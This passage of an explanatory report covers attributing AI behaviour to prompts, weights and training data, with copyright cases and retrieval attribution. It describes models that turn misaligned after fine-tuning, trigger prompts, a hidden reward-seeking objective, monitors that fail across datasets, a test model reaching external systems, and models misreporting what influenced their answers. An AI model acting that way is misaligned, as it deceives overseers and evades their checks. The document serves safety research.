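| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% | Code template |
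| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% | Class materials |

Each comparison changes a few words of the prompt and keeps the trained model fixed, so the difference in answers directly measures an input attribution. The words "in the maritime industry" caused some of the harmful answers, but they have this effect only in a model with the right training. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gives no misaligned answers inside the code template.

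Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour less surprising. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on a dataset in which 90 answers matched facts about Adolf Hitler. After training without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of its answers when the prompt used a special format from the training data. They also trained models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models almost never claimed to be Hitler when the prompt lacked that instruction, but did so in nearly all their answers when it was included. Some models also claimed to be Hitler when the prompt gave the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character.

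This limits the usefulness of prompt filters, because a filter that blocks malicious requests would let through a question about fishing or an instruction not to play a character. Even meaningless changes to a prompt can affect how harmful the answer is. Li, Dai and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight questions and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100. In four fine-tuned models, the average spread in scores between versions of the same question was 52 to 74 points.

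Developers may still be able to predict which prompts will draw harmful answers. Li, Dai and colleagues ran the original model on its future training data and on 822 test prompts, and compared the activations. After fine-tuning, prompts whose activations had been closer to those of the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This figure probably overstates the relationship, since they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning predicted alignment scores afterwards. A developer could use such predictions to choose test prompts more likely to expose a hidden problem than the usual eight.

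### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what changes inside the model. Like the transcoders in the Dallas experiment, it produces features that are rarely active, but it learns to reconstruct its input activations rather than reproduce what a layer computes.

They trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o, which gave them 2.1 million features. They then ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most. A feature that grows is only correlated with the behaviour, so the next step was to steer the model with each one. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activations:

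h′ = h + α d.

A positive α turns the feature up and a negative α turns it down. To rule out effects that came from breaking the model, they limited α so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.

Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most effective was one that Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona", which is active on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to talk a chatbot out of its rules. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned morally questionable characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthens them because they are more likely to give the bad answers in the dataset. In their account, the bad behaviour spreads because these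 characters also behave badly in other situations.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Fine-tuning made up to 35% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, while turning up a single feature in a model trained on good advice made up to 62% of answers misaligned. Steering could also repair misaligned models.

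| Model trained on bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | After turning up a suppressed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.92% | 1.67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.74% | 2.50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.50% | 1.25% |

The features in the last column relate to safety or the role of an assistant, and fine-tuning had weakened them. Random features from the same lists almost never produced misalignment when turned up, so the effect isn't a general result of steering. But the repairs didn't make the answers more coherent, and they worked less well on models trained on bad security advice. The features that were best at causing misalignment weren't always the best at suppressing it.

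Monitoring a feature is less intrusive than steering with it. In the models that Wang and colleagues tested, the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. The feature's activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. The feature may have detected a real problem that the usual questions missed, since Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on 5% insecure code misbehaved inside the code template. Testing this would require measuring both the feature and the misbehaviour triggered by the template in the same models.

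A monitor that works for one dataset may fail for another. Li, Dai and colleagues calculated a "misalignment direction" for each of several fine-tuned models from differences in activations. In the open model Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (an average cosine of 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.28%.

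They also doubt that the model turns into a generally evil character, because models that were only told to be evil didn't, on average, behave worse on prompts close to the training data. The evidence is mixed, since in Olmo the correlation was almost the same for the evil prompt (−0.66) as for fine-tuning (−0.65).

To find which pretraining texts might have taught the model its personas, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most activated the features. Many were about villains, domination and control. Fine-tuning on these pages didn't produce coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from them did, in up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random pages. This shows that the content has some effect when written as questions and answers, but testing whether the pages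 taught the model its personas would require pretraining again without them. The pages also came from a public collection that may not match the models' actual pretraining data.

### How small a change to the weights is enough

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the smallest fine-tuning that still causes the effect. According to Wang and colleagues, a rank-one change to a single weight matrix was enough. A matrix with 5,120 rows and columns holds about 26 million weights, but a rank-one change to it can be written as u vᵀ, which takes only 10,240 numbers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B with a rank-one change and with larger ones. They didn't consistently find the sudden turn in the weights that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment.

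As with edited facts, a change that works in one place doesn't show that the behaviour is located there. Subtracting all of fine-tuning's changes to the parameters restores the original model exactly, but it also removes anything useful the model learned from the same training. To keep what was useful, an engineer has to subtract only the harmful part.

Nadaf tried three edits of this kind, and all failed. They relied on a "persona subspace", a few directions in activation space that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. In one edit, Nadaf subtracted the part of the weight change that lay in this subspace. That part was only 0.3% of the total, and removing it did not reduce the misalignment. After another edit, a small push along the same directions brought the behaviour back as easily as in the unedited model. Nadaf located the harmful part in the same way for all three edits,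 so locating it differently might still work.

### How the four answers fit together

A simplified example shows why the four attributions are compatible. Suppose training on insecure code adds u vᵀ to one weight matrix, where u points in the direction of a persona feature. As in a ROME edit, this adds (v · x) u to the matrix's output for an activation x. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer when v · x is above 1, and that v · x is 0.2 for an ordinary question and 1.5 for the same question in a code template.

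There are four ways to prevent the harmful answer:

- Take away the template, which lowers v · x to 0.2.
- Subtract 1.5u from the activation.
- Delete u vᵀ from the weights.
- Train on secure code, so that u vᵀ never arises.

All four attributions are correct. The training data shaped the weights, the weights produce the activation if the prompt triggers it, and the activation leads to the answer, so it makes no sense here to divide the blame among them.

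The remedies differ in which prompts and models they cover and how long they last. Removing the template leaves u vᵀ in the weights, where another prompt can activate it. Steering applies to every prompt, but only while it is switched on, and subtracting a fixed amount also disturbs answers that were fine. Deleting u vᵀ lasts until someone trains the model on similar data again. Cleaning the data protects the next model but doesn't fix one already in use.

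Results in real models are less clear-cut, as Nadaf's main experiment shows. Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout training on bad advice cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But removing it from the activations of an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. By then the model may have had other ways to produce the same behaviour, or the removal method may have been too weak.

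Removing the same subspace from the gradients that update the weights made almost no difference (26.6% against 26.7%), possibly because changes in other directions can still cause the existing weights to produce the persona. Nadaf trained different sets of matrices in the two experiments, so the results don't show that activations matter and weights don't.

The successful intervention stopped the bad advice from spreading to other topics, but it also stopped the model from learning the advice it was trained on. All these results come from a single author and one model of 14 billion parameters.

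### Searching for a hidden objective

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, but an auditor may not. Wang and colleagues tried a partial version of this harder problem by ranking features using only the fine-tuning data, not the test prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. However, they did not test whether they could have identified which of the top 100 mattered without knowing the behaviour.

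Anthropic researchers set up a more realistic test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, the system that grades a language model's answers during training. Documents in the training data described mistakes that reward models supposedly make. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

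Three of the four teams found the objective, and all three had access to the weights and the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose the behaviour. Because they had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which was more important. Four teams are also too few to prove that prompting alone can't work. Still, the result fits the trigger experiments, where someone who doesn't know what was in the training data has little reason to ask about fishing.

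### The evidence that safety claims need

Developers increasingly have to argue that a model is safe as well as test it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Attribution can supply evidence for a safety case, but the kind of attribution has to match the claim it supports.

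| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| "This prompt caused it" | Many runs of the same model with and without the suspect words | One harmful answer to the prompt |
| "The monitor reads the right signal" | Changing the signal changes the behaviour, and the monitor also works on triggered prompts and models trained on other data | A correlation in the models used to build the monitor |
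| "The cause has been removed" | Retraining without the suspect data, or editing the weights, followed by attempts to bring the behaviour back | A clean score on the usual questions |
| "It will not recur after retraining" | Several runs of the planned training, with tests of each resulting model | A successful repair of the current model |

The first claim is about one trained model, so whoever makes it should also run the same prompt on the model as it was before fine-tuning. Otherwise a developer might blame a user's wording for a fault that fine-tuning introduced.

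The evidence required for a monitor depends on its use. An alarm that prompts a closer look can rely on a correlation if the correlation holds for new models. Steering requires evidence that the signal affects the behaviour, and the Olmo experiment shows the danger of using a direction taken from a model with different training.

A claim to have removed the cause needs the most thorough testing. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1% by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. But in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the model still gave some harmful answers when prompted with the code template after 10,000 harmless chats. Testers can try to bring the behaviour back with prompts that resemble the bad data and, if they have the weights, by pushing the activations towards the persona, as Nadaf did.

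Limits on a model's access can contain it whatever made it misbehave, but they aren't evidence that the next training run will produce a better-behaved model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its limits on network access and permissions after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards.

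That last claim is the hardest to support. Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, the safe advice seemed to repair the model within 40 examples and protect it from the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the repaired model again.

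A developer could also miss a failure by chance. In the Hitler experiment, inoculation failed in one of the ten training runs, even when judged on prompts without a trigger. If the true failure rate is one in ten, a developer who trains three models has a 73% chance (0.9³) of seeing no failures. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take 29 runs, which is feasible for a short fine-tuning job but not for the full training of a large model.

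## What a copyright claim over song lyrics has to show

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained unlawful copies of the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which manages music rights for composers, lyricists and publishers in Germany, brought the claim. The claim involved training data, weights and outputs, but the court could decide it without scoring any training example's influence or locating the weights that stored the lyrics. A copyright claimant has to show that someone copied a work, not how much the work influenced a model.

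### Nine songs and some plain questions

The Munich Regional Court's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), covers well-known songs such as "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach, "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer and "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey. GEMA's lawyers gave ChatGPT each song's title and asked for the lyrics or the chorus, then for the first and second verses. For some tests they set up custom versions of the chatbot, described them as experts on song lyrics, and switched off web search. ChatGPT did not search the web in any of these chats, so the words could not have come from a page it had just fetched, a possibility that complicates disputes over news articles.

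The answers contained large parts of the lyrics for five songs and mixed correct passages with invented ones for the other four. The chatbot gave all 25 words of the chorus of "36 Grad" correctly but made up the first verse. It also correctly gave the first four lines of "Männer", which total 15 words.

OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked these answers by trying prompts repeatedly and by telling the chatbot to act as an expert. To show how far a user can steer the output, OpenAI presented a riddle of 13 tasks, each with a one-word answer. The tasks included multiplying 6 by 6 and naming the goalkeeper called Manuel who won the 2014 World Cup with Germany (Neuer, which also means "new"). Together, the answers formed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad".

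The court thought this example helped GEMA. The riddle led the model to each word separately, whereas GEMA's prompts supplied little more than a title. With web search off, the words of an answer can come only from the prompt, the weights or chance. GEMA's prompts didn't contain the lyrics, and the court ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex, which leaves the weights as the source.

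### A copy without a location

Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or with technical help. An MP3 file counts, although it discards part of the sound and needs a player to be heard. LG München I held that the lyrics were likewise fixed in the models' parameters and that a chatbot, a screen and a simple prompt made them perceptible.

OpenAI argued that no identifiable set of data in the model embodied any of the lyrics. The court replied that the law doesn't require one, and compared the model to a type of JPEG file that scatters the information about a picture throughout the file. It also left open how memorisation works in detail. For the court, the deciding fact was that the model contained the lyrics in a form from which it could reproduce them, whether one describes this as storing the lyrics or, as OpenAI preferred, as having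 parameters that reflect what the model learned from the whole training set.

German law permits some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, summarises the ruling as allowing copies made to prepare training data but not the training itself. The judgment is slightly more favourable to developers. The court treats learning grammar, vocabulary and typical word choices as permitted analysis, and objects only when training also leaves a copy of the work in the model.

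The court treated the answers shown to users as separate infringements. It held OpenAI responsible for them because the questions were so simple that the model determined the content of the answers. GEMA lost only its claims that the chatbot had violated the lyricists' personal rights by naming them as the writers of garbled texts.

The court's finding that training transferred the lyrics into the parameters completely seems to go further than its evidence. The passages it analyses from "36 Grad" and "Männer" show this only for a chorus and four lines. GEMA argued that the models had memorised every song in full and that random word choice during output introduced the mistakes. The models' probabilities for the correct words could help to test this explanation.

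### How to measure extraction

A chatbot normally chooses each token at random, favouring those with a high probability, so a single answer shows only one of many that it could have given. A researcher with access to the probabilities doesn't need to wait for the right answer to appear. She gives the model a prompt, such as the start of a passage, looks up the probability of each correct next token, and multiplies them:

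P(passage | prompt) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ.

If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the product is 0.61, and the model will reproduce the passage in about three of every five attempts. If each has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.005, and the model will reproduce it about once in 194 attempts. That rate would rarely bother an author, but it is still strong evidence of memorisation, because a model that could only guess fairly well, with a probability of 0.3 for each token, would succeed less than once in 10²⁶ attempts.

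*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure memorisation and applies it to 200 books and 14 models in more than 3,000 experiments. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books entirely. It could be made to produce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* word for word from only the book's first few words, with the same result every time.

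These results undermine sweeping claims by both sides in copyright cases. Whether a model contains a copy of a work it was trained on depends on the model and the work, so a finding about *Harry Potter* in Llama is not evidence about "Männer" in GPT-4o. A failed extraction doesn't prove that the model contains no copy, because a different prompt might have worked.

Repetition in the training data may explain some of the variation. The Munich court cites research suggesting that models memorise a text mainly because it appears there many times, as a popular song's lyrics would if many websites copied them.

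### Melodies from a music generator

On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, a US company whose system generates recordings from text. The judgment, LG München I (2026), concerns six pieces of music, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and, again, "Atemlos". It contains separate orders against copying the music for training, keeping copies in the model, offering the model or the service to the public, and distributing the outputs.

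Proving memorisation was harder here because GEMA's staff and lawyers had typed the original lyrics into the prompt, along with the title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s". The words in the recordings were therefore not evidence that the weights contained the songs. Only the music could be evidence, since the prompts didn't specify a melody, harmony or rhythm. GEMA argued that lyrics determine little about a tune beyond which syllables are stressed.

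The number of attempts matters too. GEMA entered the same prompt 4 times for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 times for "Atemlos", then chose the output that showed the infringement most clearly. Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so GEMA had 352 recordings to choose from for "Atemlos". If only 1 recording in 100 came close to the original, the probability of getting at least one such recording would be 97%. GEMA said the other recordings infringed as well, but the share that did would be more informative than the best example. A comparison with the lyrics of songs released after training would also help by showing how often the system produces a similar tune for a song it wasn't trained on.

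According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court again found memorisation because one could extract the originals from the model. It also applied US law to the training, which took place in the United States, and rejected Suno's defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by circumventing its download protection. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages, but only for four of the six pieces.

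### Pictures in London and books in California

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The Freelance describes the Suno judgment as directly contradicting the Getty ruling. Getty, a picture agency, had sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It dropped its claims about training and outputs during the trial, partly because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. Its remaining claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that a model isn't one if it doesn't store or reproduce the pictures. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

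The two courts disagree about whether weights shaped by a work can count as a copy of it, but they also had different evidence. Getty argued that making the model would have infringed copyright if Stability had done so in Britain, an argument that didn't depend on finding its pictures inside the model. GEMA had long passages of lyrics that the model had produced from its weights. The London ruling therefore doesn't show how an English court would treat a model from which someone had extracted a whole book.

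Two US judges, ruling in June 2025, gave more weight to what reaches the public. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge assumed that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of the authors' books. He still ruled that the training was fair use, and noted that the authors had not claimed that any infringing text had reached users. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the evidence was that Llama would reproduce no more than about 50 words of any claimant's book, even with prompts designed to extract more. This is compatible with the results on *Harry Potter*, since Cooper and colleagues found that memorisation varies from book to book. Both are trial-court decisions that depend on their own evidence, so neither settles how US law treats a model that has memorised a book and will reproduce it.

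### Whether memorising is copying

OpenAI has appealed against the Munich judgment. Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the court misunderstood how the technology works. OpenAI says that models do not store copies of their training data that someone could simply retrieve, but learn statistical relationships from very large datasets and use these to generate new text. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the appeal as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, so the ruling is not final. Förster (2026), a German law professor, notes that some legal scholars agree with the lower court that the model contains a copy, but the court itself acknowledges in its judgment that the question is disputed.

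OpenAI's description is accurate for most of what a model learns. A model trained on thousands of love songs can write another without repeating any of them. But learning statistical relationships can include storing a text. If the relationships are so specific that a title and a request for the chorus are enough to produce 25 consecutive words of a particular song, they contain those words in some form.

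OpenAI also argued in court that the probabilities of the words don't exist in the model until it processes a prompt, and that "memorisation" only means the ability to produce a training text. But at least under a law about who may make copies, the weights are more like a recording than like a singer who knows the song by heart, whom nobody treats as an unlawful copy. A company can duplicate the file of weights and install it on as many servers as it likes, and each duplicate will be able to produce the song.

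A better objection is that a suitable prompt can make a language model output almost any short text. If being able to output a text were enough to show that the model contains a copy, every model would contain a copy of every lyric, including lyrics nobody has written yet. OpenAI's riddle is a good example. Counting only what the prompt didn't supply answers this objection, but it makes memorisation a matter of degree. The case is clear when a model outputs a novel after being given only the first few words. It is weaker for four lines that all begin with "Männer", because after the first two lines the pattern helps to predict the next.

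The comparison with an MP3 file is also limited, because an MP3 player produces the same song every time and has no other purpose, while ChatGPT mixed real verses with invented ones. The appeal court could accept that the model contains the passages GEMA extracted without accepting that it contains all nine lyrics in full.

### Different evidence for each part of the claim

The rulings become easier to compare if one separates three things that a claimant may have to prove.

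| Claim | Suitable evidence | Evidence in the OpenAI case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer used the song in training | Training records or, without them, a membership test | OpenAI didn't dispute it | Whether the model can reproduce the song |
| The model contains a copy | Extraction with prompts that don't supply the text | Answers to plain questions without web search | Whether a copy has reached any user |
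| The output contains a copy | A comparison of the output with the song | A comparison for each of the nine songs | Whether the words came from the weights, the prompt or a fetched page |

A membership test estimates whether a text was in the training data from how confidently the model predicts it. One common measure is perplexity,

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token and n is the number of tokens. Perplexity is 1 if the model is certain of every token and 2 if each has a probability of ½. LG München I mentions perplexity as a way to detect memorised text when the training data is unknown.

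A low prediction error doesn't by itself show that a model was trained on a song's lyrics, because some texts are easy to predict. The chorus of Rolf Zuckowski's "Es schneit" repeats its title several times, so a model could predict it well without having seen it. The test therefore needs a comparison with similar lyrics that the model can't have seen. The test can also miss songs that were in the training data, since a model may train on a text once and retain almost nothing specific about it.

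Extracting a long passage usually shows that some copy of the text was in the training data, but not which one. This matters when the source affects whether the use was lawful. OpenAI claimed that it had obtained each of the nine lyrics from at least one website that didn't block the crawler, and only records of what the crawler collected could confirm that. In the Suno case, the source was YouTube, and how Suno obtained the recordings counted against the company.

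### Why an influence score settles none of this

Suppose 500 websites in the training data contain the lyrics of "Atemlos". As with the duplicated example in the small network, leaving out any one copy would probably change nothing, so each copy's leave-one-out influence is close to zero. But the model can still recite the song, probably because the lyrics are repeated so many times.

Gradient-based influence scores can also be low because the gradient of the usual loss shrinks as the model becomes more confident, as it did in the tests on invented facts. Scores based on this gradient may therefore underrate the songs that the model predicts most confidently.

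A lyric might also strongly influence how a model rhymes or writes about heartbreak without the model reproducing a line of it. Under the Munich court's reading of the exception for text and data mining, learning such patterns is analysis and not copying. A high influence score could therefore reflect a lawful use. It might still be a reason to share revenue with the lyricist, even without infringement.

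Training-data attribution is most relevant to the legal question when a developer says that the resemblance is a coincidence. In German law, a person who independently creates the same text does not infringe copyright. Removing all 500 copies of "Atemlos" and training again would show whether the model needs them to produce the lyrics. But this would test the copies as a group without scoring any single web page, and OpenAI said that training a new model takes six months. The court rejected independent creation on the simpler grounds that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, the models contained them, and the models output them in response to plain questions.

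### Removing the lyrics from the weights

GEMA could not have identified which of GPT-4o's weights store "Atemlos", because OpenAI doesn't publish them. Even with access to the weights, any answer would have been doubtful, because the experiments on editing facts showed that successfully changing a fact doesn't reveal where the model stores it. If the court had required proof of where the lyrics were stored, probably no claimant could have won.

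Parameter attribution may be more useful once a court has ruled. The order against OpenAI forbids copies in the model as well as in the output, and a filter that blocks lyrics before they reach the user deals only with the output. GEMA made the same point about Suno's safeguards. OpenAI told the court that making a model unlearn specific content is not possible with current research. The court answered that OpenAI had known about the infringements for more than a year, which was long enough to train a new model.

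If an engineer could find and remove the weights behind a lyric, a developer might be able to comply without retraining the model from scratch. To check that the removal worked, the engineer would have to try to extract the lyric again with many different prompts, because an edited model that no longer answers "What is the chorus of 36 Grad?" might still complete the song from its first line. Preferably, the test would also measure the probabilities the model assigns to the original words.

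## Whether a chatbot's news answer came from retrieved text or from training

A Hungarian news site ran an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and Google's chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, gave a user a detailed summary of it. The site's publisher, Like Company, sued Google, and a Hungarian court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice. The publisher objects to both the model's training and its answers.

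The parties disagree about where the summary came from, and the European Copyright Society called the court reference "factually murky". According to Mondaq's *CJEU To Rule On AI Chatbots And Copyright In Landmark Case*, Google argued that Gemini neither stores nor retrieves articles and that any similarity is incidental or a hallucination. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* describes the disputed answers as replies to requests to summarise a specific web page. That suggests the chatbot fetched the page, though a chatbot that can't open a page may make up a summary from the words in the page's address.

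### The Advocate General's tests

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (3 November 2026), Maciej Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, so he treated the questions about training as hypothetical. He presumed that the chatbot had used the articles to answer users, and advised the court to focus on that use.

Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) sets out his tests:

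- An answer reproduces an article if the provider copied the article to create the answer and the article's form of expression is still recognisable, so much so that the user no longer needs the original. Facts are free to use, but a paraphrase can infringe.
- The temporary copies made during retrieval are lawful without the publisher's permission only if both the access and the final answer are lawful. Getting around a paywall or a block on automated copying makes the access unlawful.
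- Making an article available to the public is a separate infringement, and requires recognisable expression to appear systematically in the answers. One such answer isn't enough.
- The provider is responsible if such acts are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken adequate measures to prevent them.

Szpunar thought Google had probably not infringed in this case, because the summary didn't seem to keep the article's expression and Google seemed to have suitable safeguards. He left the final assessment to the Hungarian court.

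The EU court adviser's opinion isn't binding, but the court follows most such opinions, according to Landauro and Foo (2026) in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*. The court had not ruled by the end of November 2026, and Rzeczpospolita expects a judgment in 2027 (*Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE*).

### A retrieved article is an input

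In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches for documents related to the user's question q and places the passages it finds, C, in the prompt. The model then computes its answer from both:

f((C, q), θ).

The article is part of the input, like the asthma entry in the patient's record. To test whether it affected the answer, one deletes it from C, keeps the question and the model fixed, and asks again, preferably several times. Testing the article's effect as training data would require retraining the model without it.

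The result also depends on when one deletes the article. Deleting it before the search may lead the system to fetch another site's report of the same story in its place. Deleting it after the search keeps the other passages fixed and tests only what this article added to them.

### Scoring every sentence with ContextCite

Deleting one sentence at a time takes a run for every sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use fewer runs:

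1. Split the retrieved text into parts, usually sentences.
2. Choose random sets of sentences to keep, with every possible set equally likely.
3. For each set, compute the probability p that the model gives to its original answer when only those sentences are in the prompt.
4. Convert p to log-odds.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The coefficients are the scores.

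An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the penalty allows the method to work with a small number of runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Datamodels use nearly the same method, with training examples in place of sentences.

Suppose the system retrieves two articles about the dolphins, and the model gives its answer a probability of 0.98 (log-odds of 3.9) if at least one is in the prompt and 0.02 (log-odds of −3.9) if neither is. Deleting either article alone doesn't change the probability, so one-at-a-time deletion gives both a score of 0. ContextCite also deletes both together, and without the penalty it gives each article a score of 3.9.

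Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, it matched or beat one-at-a-time deletion, attention weights, gradients and text similarity, both at finding the sentences whose removal most reduced the answer's probability and at predicting the effects of random removals. Attention weights came close on Llama but did badly on Phi-3. When the text contained a planted malicious instruction, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

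*AttriBoT* (2024) is meant to reduce computation further by approximating one-at-a-time deletion. It does so partly by running a smaller model in place of the original, which makes the scores less faithful to the original model.

### Sources that support an answer without having caused it

A source can support an answer that the model would have given without it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it helped to cause it. Whether a source is corroborative depends only on the texts of the source and the statement, while whether it is contributive depends on the model that wrote the statement.

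Worledge and colleagues apply "contributive" only to training sources. A source contributed to an answer if a model trained without it would answer differently, and they suggest judging the difference by meaning. For example, if the answer for the moon's diameter changed from 3,475 kilometres to "at least 3,000 kilometres", the source contributed, but a change to 3,475,000 metres wouldn't count because the meaning is the same.

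Cohen-Wang and colleagues extend the term to retrieved text. They point out that a sentence the model misread contributed to the answer even though the sentence doesn't support it.

Szpunar's test for reproduction has a causal condition and a textual one. The provider must have copied the article to create the answer, and the article's expression must be recognisable in the answer, which one can check by comparing the texts. It is not enough that the article supports the answer's facts, since an article can support every fact in a lawful summary.

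Chatbots often show citations with their answers, and the usual check is whether the cited passage supports the claim. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether the answer had come from the retrieved passages. They took a number, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The model had relied on the passages if it gave the false number, and on its training if it gave the original.

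Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of claims came from training rather than retrieved text. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from training still carried a citation. An automated check for support did no better than chance at distinguishing these claims from those based on retrieved text.

The exact rates are uncertain. The researchers first forgot to change the passages' titles, so the models could still read the true number there. Correcting this roughly halved the rates. The rate also depends on how believable the false year is. For the open model Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the false year was 2 to 5 years from the true one and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. A model may therefore use a genuine article but reject an altered version of it.

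### Asking the model what it used

A chatbot could also state which information its answer depended on. *Did the Model Use That?* tests such statements by rerunning the model without that information. The information counts as influential if the model gives the answer the information points to when it is included, but at most once in four attempts without it. It counts as non-influential if the model gives that answer at least three times out of four without it.

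Eleven frontier models did poorly at reporting whether a user's suggested answer had influenced them. Nine of them mentioned the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it influenced their answer. GPT-5 mini mentioned it in 71% of such cases, but also in 65% of the cases where the suggestion made no difference.

The proposed remedy, CREDIT, fine-tunes a model on its own answers, each ending with a line stating what the model relied on. CREDIT keeps the reasoning and answer but corrects this line. The corrected line names the information if removing it would have changed the answer, and otherwise reads "none". The table shows results for user suggestions with the open model Qwen3-8B. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, so guessing scores 0.50.

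| Method | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions not named | Non-influential suggestions named |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| An instruction to name only information that changed the answer | 0.51 | 96% | 3% |
| Training to acknowledge influence in the reasoning | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| CREDIT with the correct lines shuffled between examples | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| CREDIT | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

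The third method taught the model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, where balanced accuracy was 0.74, but this did not carry over to the answer users see. The shuffled version shows that learning the format isn't enough. Three other open models started between 0.60 and 0.80 and reached 0.85 to 0.90 with CREDIT.

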